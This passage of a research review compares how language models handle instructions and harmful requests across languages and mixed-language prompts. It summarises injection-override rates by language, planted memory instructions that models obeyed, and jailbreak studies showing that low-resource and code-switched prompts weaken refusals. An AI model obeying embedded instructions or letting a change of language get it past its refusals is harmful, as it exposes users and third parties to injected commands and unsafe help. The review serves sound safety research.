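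Lower-ranking instructions were usually hardest to override when they were in English, but mostly by a small margin. GPT-5 scored above 96% in every language. The paper gives detailed figures for five other models, and four of them scored lowest when the lower-ranking instruction was in English. The gap to the next language was 3.1 points for GPT-5 mini, 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.8 for Mistral Small and less than 0.5 for Qwen3-30B. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest when that instruction was in Chinese, by about eight points.

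Hindi differed more, and was the easiest language to override in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-30B and Mistral Small (by almost 11 points in Mistral Small). The combinations of English and Hindi show how much the scores depend on which language the higher-ranking instruction is in. The figures are average scores, so a higher number means the lower-ranking instruction did less damage.

| Sources in conflict | Both English | Both Hindi | English outranks Hindi | Hindi outranks English |
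|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System prompt over tool output** | 55.1% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 51.1% |
| **System prompt over user message** | 45.9% | 42.1% | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| **User message over tool output** | 54.6% | 55.9% | 64.8% | 59.7% |

A higher-priority English instruction prevailed most often when the competing instruction was in Hindi. With the languages reversed, the score fell by between 5 and 15 points. Chinese competed about as well as English against a higher-priority Hindi instruction, with scores of 51.4%, 42.2% and 59.2%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the weakness of the higher-priority Hindi instruction rather than from anything particular to English.

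Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher when the higher-ranking instruction was in English, at 71% compared with between 56% and 60% in any other language. This gap is much larger than any advantage English gave embedded instructions. At least with this model, writing the system prompt in English may help a developer more than writing the injection in English helps an attacker.

Of the 13 models, 12 scored higher when the two instructions were in different languages, and the average gain over all 13 was 3 points. The difference was larger when a user's message competed with tool output, where the average score was 62.0% for different languages and 55.7% for the same language. Moon and colleagues suggest that the contrast helps a model tell the sources apart. These results go against the idea, left open by the Google Translate tests, that models are more likely to follow an instruction just because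 it is in a different language from the text around it.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's scores suggest that language may stop mattering once a model reliably follows the ranking of its sources. However, the newer assistants in the memory experiments were not that reliable. GPT-5.5 obeyed the planted instruction almost every time in OpenAI's own setup.

### Does English have special force?

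English commands have no inherent advantage, since they do not win out across all models and surrounding languages. General-purpose models in the 2024 competition obeyed English less often than Czech or Japanese, Qwen3-32B followed Russian instructions at least as readily as English ones, and Chinese was the hardest language to override in Llama 3.1 70B.

Models obeyed English commands much more often than commands in other languages only in the peer review study and in the tests of GPT-OSS-20B, and in both cases the rest of the prompt was also in English. The advantage of English shrank or reversed in the competition and in the experiments by Moon and colleagues, which paired English commands with instructions or tasks in other languages. A language match between the command and the rest of the prompt therefore explains the results better than English itself does. The figures from Moon and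 colleagues also support this explanation, because models followed the lower-ranking instruction slightly more often when both instructions were in the same language. A match can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-32B received the same English prompts as GPT-OSS-20B and showed no clear preference for English commands.

The more consistent result is that models obey embedded instructions less often in some languages. Arabic instructions failed on Llama 3, Irish and Swahili ones had the least effect on Qwen, and Hindi ones were the most easily overridden in several models. The simplest explanation is that a model obeys embedded instructions in a language about as readily as it follows other instructions in that language. Developers train instruction following mostly in English, so English would rank at or near the top without being a special case. This would also explain why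 results vary less between languages for Qwen, whose developers train it heavily on languages other than English, than for GPT-OSS.

On this account, models resist commands in Arabic or Hindi because they follow instructions poorly in those languages, and the resistance would disappear as they improve. Shi and colleagues warn more generally against mistaking a model's lack of ability for security.

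The account does not explain the Google Translate case very well. French and German are not weak languages for Gemini, and in the experiments by Moon and colleagues, instructions in those languages were on average only a few points easier to override than English ones. Such a small difference is unlikely to make an English line work repeatedly while French and German lines fail. None of these studies varied the output language alone, so they can't show whether the English line worked because it matched the language Translate was producing.

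## How well do models follow ordinary instructions when languages are mixed?

Most people who mix languages in a prompt are making ordinary requests rather than attacks. A Spanish-speaking employee might ask in Spanish for a Chinese summary of an English email thread. How well models handle such requests may also help explain the attack results, since a model may obey embedded instructions in a language about as readily as it follows any other instructions in that language.

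### Varying the instruction, content and response languages

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, give the example of the email thread and describe MTM-Bench, a test in which the instruction, content and response languages vary independently. Each can be English, Spanish or Chinese, which gives 27 combinations. The researchers wrote 90 short tasks and made a version of each for every combination, so each of the 20 models answered 2,430 items.

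In a third of the tasks, the model must identify a writer's real opinion behind ironic or misleading wording. In another third, it must give the final value of something that changes during the text, such as a deadline. In the rest, it must describe an update, such as a change of room, entirely in the response language.

In one of the update tasks, an English text announces that a workshop has moved from Room 401 to Room 327 and will still take place. The instruction asks for one sentence in Chinese and allows proper nouns to stay as they are. Each response gets a 0 or 1 for meaning, for language and for meeting the stated constraints. A single Chinese sentence that gives the right room and says the workshop is still on gets 1 for all three. If the model leaves "Room 327" in English, it gets 0 for language, because Chinese has its own way to write a room number. If it gives the new room as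 401, it gets 0 for meaning, and if it uses two sentences, it gets 0 for constraints.

*Joint success* is the product of the three marks:

joint success = meaning × language × constraints

A response therefore fails if any one of its marks is 0. Mean joint success was 0.745, so about three responses in four passed on all three counts. The separate averages were 0.893 for meaning, 0.905 for language and 0.880 for constraints. Joint success is higher than the product of these averages, 0.711, because some responses fail in more than one way. It ranged from 0.537 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.840 for Qwen3-Max, with GPT-5.4 at 0.799.

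Zhan and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much joint success changes when Spanish or Chinese replaces English in each role, allowing for differences between models and between tasks.

| Change from English | Effect on joint success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish instruction** | +0.011 | −0.005 to 0.026 |
| **Chinese instruction** | −0.007 | −0.026 to 0.012 |
| **Spanish content** | +0.029 | 0.011 to 0.047 |
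| **Chinese content** | +0.021 | −0.003 to 0.044 |
| **Spanish response** | −0.108 | −0.147 to −0.070 |
| **Chinese response** | −0.113 | −0.153 to −0.073 |

Requiring a Spanish or Chinese response lowers instruction-following scores by about 11 percentage points. The effects of the instruction language are too small to distinguish from zero, and Spanish content gives slightly better results than English content.

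But the language of the instruction or content can still matter in a particular prompt. The regression averages over all 27 combinations, in which Spanish, English and Chinese content each match the response language a third of the time, so any benefit from matching cancels out. The drop in performance from a mismatch becomes visible if we group the combinations by whether the instruction, content or response language differs from the other two.

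| Language that differs from the others | Joint success |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.829 |
| **Instruction** | 0.795 |
| **Content** | 0.746 |
| **Response** | 0.694 |
| **All three differ** | 0.705 |

English, Spanish and Chinese appear equally often in every role in each of these groups, so a general weakness in Spanish or Chinese can't explain the differences. Switching languages lowers joint success by about 3 points when only the instruction is in a different language, and by more than 13 when only the response is. Adding a third language makes little difference. Twelve of the 20 models did worse when only the response language differed than when all three languages differed.

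How much performance drops also depends on how much the model has to write. In the tasks that require a final value, the answer is often just a time or a name, and Chinese responses scored as well as English ones (0.746 against 0.743). In the update tasks, the models often kept English words such as "Room", "Building" or "Hall" in Spanish responses.

Many Spanish speakers wouldn't mind "Room 327" in an otherwise good sentence, so the strict marking makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is in practice. The automatic marking also makes mistakes. Human checkers changed at least one mark on 7.3% of 300 routine responses, and in a separate set of difficult cases they disagreed with the automatic marks more often for Spanish and Chinese responses than for English ones. Gaps of a few points between models therefore mean little, but marking errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 13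 points.

### When the user doesn't name a response language

MTM-Bench always specifies the response language, but people usually don't. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English. The user specified the language of the answer in only 45 of them, about 13%.

The researchers tested five models on two kinds of prompt that don't specify which language to answer in. The simpler kind puts noun phrases from one language into a sentence in the other. One example is an English question about why people do warm-up sets before the main exercise, with "warm-up sets" and "exercise" written in Korean. The other kind gives the instruction in one language and the text to work on in the other.

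Native speakers of Korean and English judged which language a model should answer in. For mixed-language sentences, they expected the matrix language, which is the one that supplies the grammar. They expected a summary or explanation in the language of the instruction, and an edit or continuation in the language of the text. For more than 90% of the prompts, they said an answer in the wrong language would be more than a trivial annoyance.

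When Korean sentences contained English nouns, the models almost always answered in Korean, as expected. When English sentences contained Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered in English less than a quarter of the time. The three open-weight models answered in English between about half and three quarters of the time. The same thing happened with other languages. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 9% of the time when the nouns were Chinese and 17% when they were Indonesian. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so the difference in script can't fully explain the effect.

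All five models almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so their problem was choosing a language, not writing in it. Their choices followed superficial features of the prompt. They answered in Korean more often when the prompt contained more Korean characters. The language of the last word (Korean in the question about warm-up sets, which ends with the word for "exercise") also predicted the language of the answer, but the language of the first word didn't.

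Oh and colleagues also told the models to choose a language before answering. This often made the results worse. On average, more than 92% of answers were in the language the model had chosen, so most mistakes came from choosing the wrong language.

Chat training seems to contribute to the tendency to answer in Korean. In both the Qwen and Olmo families, versions trained on human preferences answered in Korean more often than the base models did. Oh and colleagues suggest that the mixed-language examples in training data mostly have non-English answers. Alternatively, developers may have overcorrected for earlier models that replied in English to people writing in other languages. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but further training did reduce the tendency in Olmo 3.1. A short round on about 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers raised the share of English answers to English sentences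 with Korean nouns from 57% to 66%.

Preference training also made stray characters from unrelated scripts more common in Olmo's answers to Korean sentences. They appeared in 0.2% of the base model's answers and 7.8% of the trained model's. In one answer about Korea's liberation from Japan, the model wrote part of the word for "colonialism" in Russian letters.

### Switching back to English during a conversation

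A user can also change language between turns. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, machine-translated 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. In the final message, the user switched from English to one of these languages in some versions, and from one of them to English in others. The table shows how often each model answered in the language of that final message.

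| Model | Switch from English | Switch back to English |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| **Command R+** | 89.3% | 0.8% |

All five models usually followed a switch from English to another language. Only GPT-5 followed the switch back to English nearly as reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ almost always continued in the other language.

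Kim and colleagues call the behaviour of those two models context-anchoring, but whether Claude kept to the language of the conversation depended on the languages involved. It followed 96% of switches out of English and 81% of switches from Spanish to Arabic, but only 19% from Arabic to Spanish. Its tendency not to return to English resembles the preference for non-English answers that Oh and colleagues found in other models.

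The earlier turns may reinforce this behaviour. In a conversation translated into Spanish, the assistant's previous replies are all in Spanish, so the model has several examples to continue from. Gemini 3 Pro followed the switch back to English in 82% of short conversations but only 61% of long ones. Conversation length had less effect on the other models.

Continuing in Spanish after a message in English isn't always a mistake, since a bilingual user may not want to change the language of the conversation. But it is a problem when the model has been told which language to use. Kim and colleagues told the models in a system prompt to always respond in the language of the user's latest message, but Claude still answered in English only 7.1% of the time, and Command R+ only 0.7%.

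This looks inconsistent with the near-perfect results that Oh and colleagues got by naming the language. The difference may be because a rule about the latest message requires the model to work out which language to use, whereas "respond in English" states it. When Oh and colleagues gave a general rule for choosing the language, the results varied greatly between models. For English sentences with Korean nouns, the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of English answers from 22% to 97% but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75% to 26%.

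### The same system prompt in four languages

Developers often write a system prompt in one language for users who write in another. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) tested this setup with the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mason used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and kept the user's messages in English. Mason then wrote one test message for each of 22 instructions and scored how well four models followed them, from 0 to 1.

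The average scores differed modestly between languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 with the English prompt and 0.74 with the Spanish one. Mistral Medium 3.1 did worst in English (0.73) and best in Mandarin (0.82). Scores on individual instructions varied far more. Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin on an instruction not to use the agent's to-do list while committing code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the reverse.

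Each of these reversals rests on a very small sample. Each score comes from one test message, run three times at a setting that makes a model's responses nearly identical. All 22 instructions come from a single system prompt, and no native speaker checked the translations. In some tests, the model graded its own responses. The paper gives the number of these tests as 7 in one place and 18 in another.

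Some of the differences seem to come from the translation. The English prompt tells the agent to hand certain work to a helper called Explore. The Spanish version turned that name into an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The Mandarin version put the word for "prefer" in bold, and Haiku's score on that instruction rose from 0.50 to 1.00.

Mason instead proposes that commands carry different social force in different languages and that models have learned these conventions. To test this, Mason rewrote the rule about the to-do list as a statement of fact, listing the tool as disabled. The variance in scores between languages fell by 81%, and Haiku's Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. None of the 21 unchanged instructions showed as large a fall in variance, which gives a p-value of 0.045 (1 in 22), the lowest this test can produce with 22 instructions. The rewrite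 also replaced a conditional rule with a plain list, so the improvement may come from clearer wording rather than a less commanding tone.

In another experiment, Mason removed instructions one at a time. With the English prompt, every removal lowered Haiku's overall score, while with the Spanish prompt most removals raised it. Mason takes this as evidence that the Spanish instructions interfere with each other. But Mason ran this experiment only on Haiku and did not test whether the difference between the languages could be due to chance.

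The much larger study by Moon and colleagues also found that the best language for a high-ranking instruction depends on the model. English worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese for Qwen3-30B and German for Mistral Small. The gap between the best and worst languages was between 5 and 15 points, far smaller than Mason's reversals.

### Do models understand text that mixes languages?

A model may also fail because it doesn't understand the mixed text. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CodeMixQA, a set of difficult factual questions. GPT-5.2 rewrote the English questions as mixtures of English and 12 other languages. Four of the languages, including Hindi and Urdu, appear both in their own script and in Latin letters.

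On average, 11 models lost about 11% of their score on the mixed questions, which amounts to only a few points. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8, and GPT-OSS-120B, which lost more than most, fell from 28.3 to 22.2. The script made no consistent difference. GPT-4.1 did about equally well with Bengali in either script, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.7 with Bengali script and 11.8 with Latin letters.

However, Winata and colleagues compared the mixed questions only with the English originals. Without a version entirely in Hindi, for instance, we can't tell whether the mixing caused the loss or whether the models do worse with Hindi in general. The questions also depend on obscure facts, so a model may understand a question but fail to recall the answer when a key term is in another language.

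Mohamed and colleagues do have scores for the unmixed versions in both languages. They put foreign nouns into English tests and English nouns into tests in Arabic, German, French and Chinese. The table gives the two largest models' average accuracy for English paired with Arabic and with French.

| Text | Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | Qwen 2.5 72B, Arabic | Llama 3.1 70B, French | Qwen 2.5 72B, French |
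|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All English** | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| **English with other nouns** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| **Other language with English nouns** | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| **All in the other language** | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Scores on both mixtures of Arabic and English fall between those on the two unmixed versions, so mixing appears to hurt performance compared with English but help compared with Arabic. The effect is larger in models with weak Arabic. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 0.35 on the Arabic tests and 0.48 when they contained English nouns. The 11% loss on CodeMixQA could have the same explanation.

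English text with French nouns scored slightly below both unmixed versions, by one point for Llama and three for Qwen. Weak French can't explain much of this drop, because both large models are nearly as good in French as in English. This suggests that mixing itself slightly lowers scores. French text with English nouns showed no such drop, perhaps because English terms are common in the French text that models are trained on.

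Random replacements lowered scores about as much as replacements that respect grammar, though Mohamed and colleagues had expected them to do more damage. Using more languages didn't consistently lower scores further. On the general knowledge test, Llama 70B scored 0.77 in English, 0.72 with Arabic and Chinese nouns, and 0.70 with nouns from all four languages. Qwen 72B scored 0.77, 0.74 and 0.73 in the same conditions, but some smaller models did no worse with four languages than with two.

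Adding a notice that the text mixes English with another language helped one of the two large models and hurt the other. It raised Qwen 72B's scores to between 0.70 and 0.72, slightly above its score for plain English. Qwen could evidently understand the mixed text, although the notice may also have helped in other ways, since the English baseline didn't include it. The notice reduced Llama 70B's accuracy on English with Arabic nouns from 0.66 to 0.53.

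### Does switching harm understanding or control of the output language?

Mixing languages harms both understanding and control of the output language, but the harm to control is larger and easier to demonstrate. In MTM-Bench, the average mark for language fell from 0.975 on prompts entirely in one language to 0.860 on prompts where only the response language differed. The mark for constraints fell from 0.910 to 0.860, and the mark for meaning from 0.920 to 0.880. Even the fall in meaning may be partly a writing problem, because a model can understand an update and still describe it badly in Chinese.

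Kim and colleagues separate accuracy from reply language more clearly, because they scored whether each answer was correct regardless of its language. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 48.5% of the time when the whole conversation was in another language and 49.9% when the user switched back to English, even though it seldom replied in English. Gemini 3 Pro stayed between 70% and 72% throughout. Kim and colleagues conclude that switching doesn't impair performance, but GPT-5 is a possible exception. Its accuracy fell from 58.7% to 52.5% when the user switched back to English, while repeated runs of the same test typically differed by at most 3 points.

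How much understanding suffers seems to depend mainly on how well the model knows the other language. The models in both comprehension studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap with English has since narrowed or closed in widely used languages. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 medical exam questions correctly in both Spanish and English. Models still do worse in less well-resourced languages. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), six frontier models were less accurate on facts about Nigeria in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Neither 2026 study mixed languages within a prompt, but together they suggest that adding Spanish to an English request should now have little effect on understanding, while adding Yorùbá may still reduce it.

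Better understanding of mixed-language input doesn't necessarily help a model choose the right output language. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were worse at this than three smaller open-weight models. Better understanding also doesn't make a model safer, because a model that understands a harmful mixed-language request is better able to carry it out if it fails to refuse.

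## How much do non-English and mixed-language prompts weaken refusals?

Many models refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages than in English, and mixing languages sometimes lowers refusals further. We can tell how much the mixing contributes only if we know how a model responds to the request written entirely in each language.

Researchers usually have another model, the judge, label each response. Some studies count refusals and others count harmful answers. The two don't always add up to 100%, because a model that doesn't refuse may have misunderstood the request or given a useless answer.

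### Requests entirely in another language

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the English prompts. The rate averaged about 4% for both models in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, it averaged 15% for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4. An attacker who tried all nine translations of each prompt would have got at least one harmful answer for 45% of the prompts on ChatGPT and 27% on GPT-4.

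Deng and colleagues also put a published English jailbreak text before each harmful prompt, which turned the non-English versions into mixed-language prompts. GPT-4's compliance rate was 28% when the harmful prompt was in English and averaged 41% when it was in another language. The jailbreak text was always in English, so this test can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of writing the harmful prompt in another language.

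In later tests on open-weight models, the size of the gap depended on the model. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to the 375 versions of those prompts in five other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that the same model refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has much more text online than Bengali. Qwen2.5 7B refused about as many unsafe prompts in other languages as in English.

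In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that single prompts translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu were ineffective at getting harmful responses from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Multi-turn conversations worked far better, even in English, where the share of harmful responses ranged from 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84% for GPT-4o mini.

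### Ten models in 79 languages

The largest recent figures come from Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, who tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone wanted to exclude requests that a model already answers unsafely in English, since translation can't be to blame for those. The bypass rate therefore covers only requests that the model handled safely in English:

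bypass rate = requests handled safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests handled safely in English

Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the ten models, but these rates are an unreliable basis for ranking them. Migone found that nine of the ten changed rank across three ways of applying the English condition, even though all three estimate the same quantity from the same responses.

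Comparing models' bypass rates can mislead when each rate covers only the requests that model handled safely in English. Suppose model A handles 100 English requests safely, while model B handles only the 60 most blatant ones safely. In Swahili, A fails on 25 of its 100 requests and B fails on 9 of its 60, so B looks safer, with a bypass rate of 15% against A's 25%. But 20 of A's 25 failures are among the 40 subtler requests that B already failed in English, which B's rate leaves out. On the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English, A's rate is 8% and B's is still 15%.

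The bypass rate also counts only requests that get a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in the other language, not the reverse. If a model answered each request unsafely 10% of the time, at random, in every language, about 10% of the requests it handled safely in English would get an unsafe answer in Swahili. The bypass rate would be 10% even though language had no effect. Running the English prompts a second time would show how much of a bypass rate is due to chance.

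Bypass rates were highest in certain language families, and this pattern was broadly similar across models. Migone warns that faulty translations could partly explain it. However, models also differed in which languages were riskiest, and those differences remained after all of Migone's controls.

In 2025, Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data, published what appears to be an earlier account of the same study. If so, the model responses are at least a year old, and the finding suits the company's business.

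### Separating the language from the model and the prompt

A single compliance rate doesn't show why a model failed to refuse. Its safeguards may be weak in general, or the prompt may be hard to recognise as harmful. The language may also weaken refusals, either for every prompt or for that one in particular. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail prompts. They tested 61 configurations from five model families, each a model with a particular setting for how random its outputs are, and ran every prompt ten times in each of ten languages.

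Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a right answer. The equation is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | What it stands for |
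|---|---|
| **θ** | the model's general robustness |
| **δ** | how much more or less robust this model is in this language |
| **β** | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| **γ** | how much harder the language makes prompts in general |
| **τ** | how much harder the language makes this particular prompt |
| **α** | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

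The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%. For a model with θ = 3 and a prompt with β = 1 and α = 1, the difference in English is 2, because the last three language terms are zero by definition, and the chance of a safe response is 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 for every prompt (γ) and another 1 for this one (τ), the difference shrinks to 0.5 and the chance falls to 62%. Two thirds of the reduction in the difference is specific to this prompt.

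Each term reflects a different pattern of failures. If most models do worse on most prompts in Swahili, γ rises. If most models do worse on one Swahili prompt, its τ rises, and if one model does worse than the others in Swahili, its δ falls. But a general difficulty with a language could be mistaken for many prompt-specific ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have a small τ unless the data showed otherwise.

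Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest compliance rate in English. The difference was largest for Grok, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed misunderstanding, and English was still 6 to 9 points above every low-resource language after correcting for them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference.

The 22 configurations cover far fewer than 22 models, because the same model appears at several sampling settings. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. DeepSeek complied with only about 3% of prompts overall, so its worse result in English rests on few prompts. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would suggest. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but with eight fewer from Grok and eight more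 from GPT. The reversal therefore also occurs outside MultiJail, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

The effect of language also varied by prompt. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more often in prompts about theft and weapons than in prompts about abstract harms such as discrimination. Responses in low-resource languages also varied more from run to run, so running each prompt only once is least reliable in those languages.

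In earlier work too, English prompts sometimes got the least safe responses. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Llama 3.1 responded safely to 55% of English prompts in the propaganda category and 96.5% of the German versions. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found that models were safer in languages with plenty of training text when requests were plain, but more vulnerable to adversarial prompts in those languages. This may be because an attack works only if the model can interpret it.

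These results are compatible with Migone's, because a measure that only includes requests handled safely in English can't detect models that are safer in other languages, however common such models are.

### Mixing up to ten languages in a sentence

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) used the MultiJail prompts to test language mixing within sentences. GPT-4o combined the ten language versions of each prompt into a single prompt containing almost eight languages on average. People don't normally mix this many languages, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary bilingual users. The table gives averages for the six models in the paper's main comparison, all from 2024 or earlier.

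| Prompt language | Harmful responses | Responses containing a refusal | Relevant responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 14% | 97% | 93% |
| **Chinese** | 17% | 89% | 93% |
| **Korean** | 22% | 82% | 87% |
| **Javanese** | 26% | 62% | 63% |
| **Mixed** | 30% | 54% | 74% |

Yoo and colleagues report that mixed-language prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English prompts, but their averages work out to more than twice as many. The English average is 46.7% of the mixed-language average, so the published figure may be a mistake.

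The English baseline is also odd, because 98.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's English responses contained a refusal but 15.4% were judged harmful. Nearly all of those judged harmful must therefore have contained a refusal too. Deng and colleagues had found that an earlier version of the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the same English prompts. Some models refuse and then give harmful details, but the judge may also have been too strict. The fall in refusals is probably a better guide to the effect of language than the harmful rate.

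Most of that fall also happens without mixing. Writing the whole prompt in Javanese lowered refusals by 36 points, and the mixture lowered them by about 8 more. Even this extra drop may not come from mixing, because the mixtures contained Bengali and Swahili, which the comparison doesn't test separately. One of those languages alone might weaken refusals as much as the mixture did. In the 2023 tests, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 28% of the Bengali prompts, more than three times its average for Swahili and Javanese.

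Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception, giving harmful responses to 3.2% of the mixed prompts, compared with 8.9% of the Javanese prompts and 13.4% of the Korean ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the English originals were in its training data, since many came from a dataset that Anthropic published.

They then varied the number of languages from two to ten, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Both models gave more harmful responses as the number rose. But larger mixtures are also more likely to include a low-resource language. Only 24 of the 45 possible pairs include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, while every mixture of eight languages includes at least one of them. With the number fixed at six, harmful responses increased with the share of low-resource languages, which shows that the choice of languages matters independently of their number.

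The wording of the translation also matters. Harmful responses to mixed-language prompts fell from 30% to 26% when an AI model, rather than human translators, translated the prompts before they were mixed. Human-translated prompts in Javanese alone also had a rate of 26%, so changing the translator had about as much effect as switching from a mixture to plain Javanese. Yoo and colleagues think the human translators used more slang, which hid the harmful intent better.

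### Does mixing add risk beyond the languages mixed?

A fair test would compare a mixture of two languages with each language alone. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) come close to this in *SpeechJBB*, using spoken requests. They translated 100 harmful English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and used GPT-4o to mix the versions in pairs, replacing roughly half the words. Native speakers checked the results, which were converted to audio with speech software and given to nine models that accept audio.

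Prompts that mixed English with another language had an average compliance rate of 17.0%, close to the 16.4% for single-language prompts. Prompts that mixed two languages other than English averaged 20.9%. However, the single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest compliance rate, so replacing English with German would raise that average even without any mixing.

We can allow for this by assuming the extreme case, in which a model never complied in English. All its single-language failures would then come from the other four languages, so their average failure rate would be 1.25 times the average for all five. If the mixed pairs still score higher than that, the languages alone can't explain the result.

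| Model | One language | Ceiling for the four non-English languages | English mixed with another | Two non-English languages mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| **Gemma 3n** | 4.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| **Qwen3-Omni** | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 6.8% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Omni** | 8.8% | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| **Audio Flamingo 3** | 23.6% | 29.5% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
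| **Gemma 4** | 24.2% | 30.3% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| **SALMoNN** | 24.8% | 31.0% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| **Voxtral** | 46.8% | 58.5% | 47.8% | 49.8% |

Six of the nine models exceeded the ceiling, and the first four reached about twice the ceiling or more. Each of the four languages appears in the same number of pairs, so an uneven choice of languages can't explain the gap. For these models, mixing two non-English languages seems to add risk of its own. SALMoNN, by contrast, complied much less with mixed speech.

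The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, partly because the judge and human annotators often disagreed over whether an answer was irrelevant or compliant. Their agreement was lowest, at 77%, for the non-English pairs, where 9.3% of answers were irrelevant, compared with 2.0% for single languages. The judge and annotators almost never confused refusals with compliance, so the fall in refusals from 81.5% to 69.8% is more certain. Synthetic speech that changes language every few words may also be harder to follow than text that does the same.

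A controlled test on text found smaller effects. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split 190 harmful requests into the words that ask for something and the words that describe the harmful content. They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request, and kept the rest of the sentence in English.

Translating the harmful content lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate by about 8 percentage points in Chinese and 7 in Spanish. It lowered DeepSeek's by 6 points in Spanish and had no clear effect in Chinese. Translating the request words had no detectable effect on either model. In a later extension, Mistral Small 4's refusal rate was 13.7 points higher when only the request words were in Spanish than when only the harmful content was. GPT-5.4 mini refused more than 97% of requests in every version.

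The same two languages can have different effects depending on which words are in which language. But the harmful content is longer than the request words, so the difference could be due to the amount of translated text. Yoo and colleagues' mixtures vary both which words are translated and how many, which makes their results hard to trace to any one cause.

This experiment can also test whether mixing languages itself weakens refusals. If a mismatch between the two parts weakened them, putting both parts in Spanish would remove the mismatch, and refusals should fall by less than the sum of the two separate effects. Only one of eight such tests showed a clear difference of this kind, 4.7 points for DeepSeek in Spanish. Even that difference could have another cause, since changing the second part can't reduce refusals of requests that DeepSeek already answers after the first part changes.

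Every version with translated words still contained some English, so this test can't rule out a larger effect in sentences with no English. A larger effect there would fit the speech results, where mixing with English changed little. English may help a model recognise harmful intent because so much safety training is in English, but neither study tested this.

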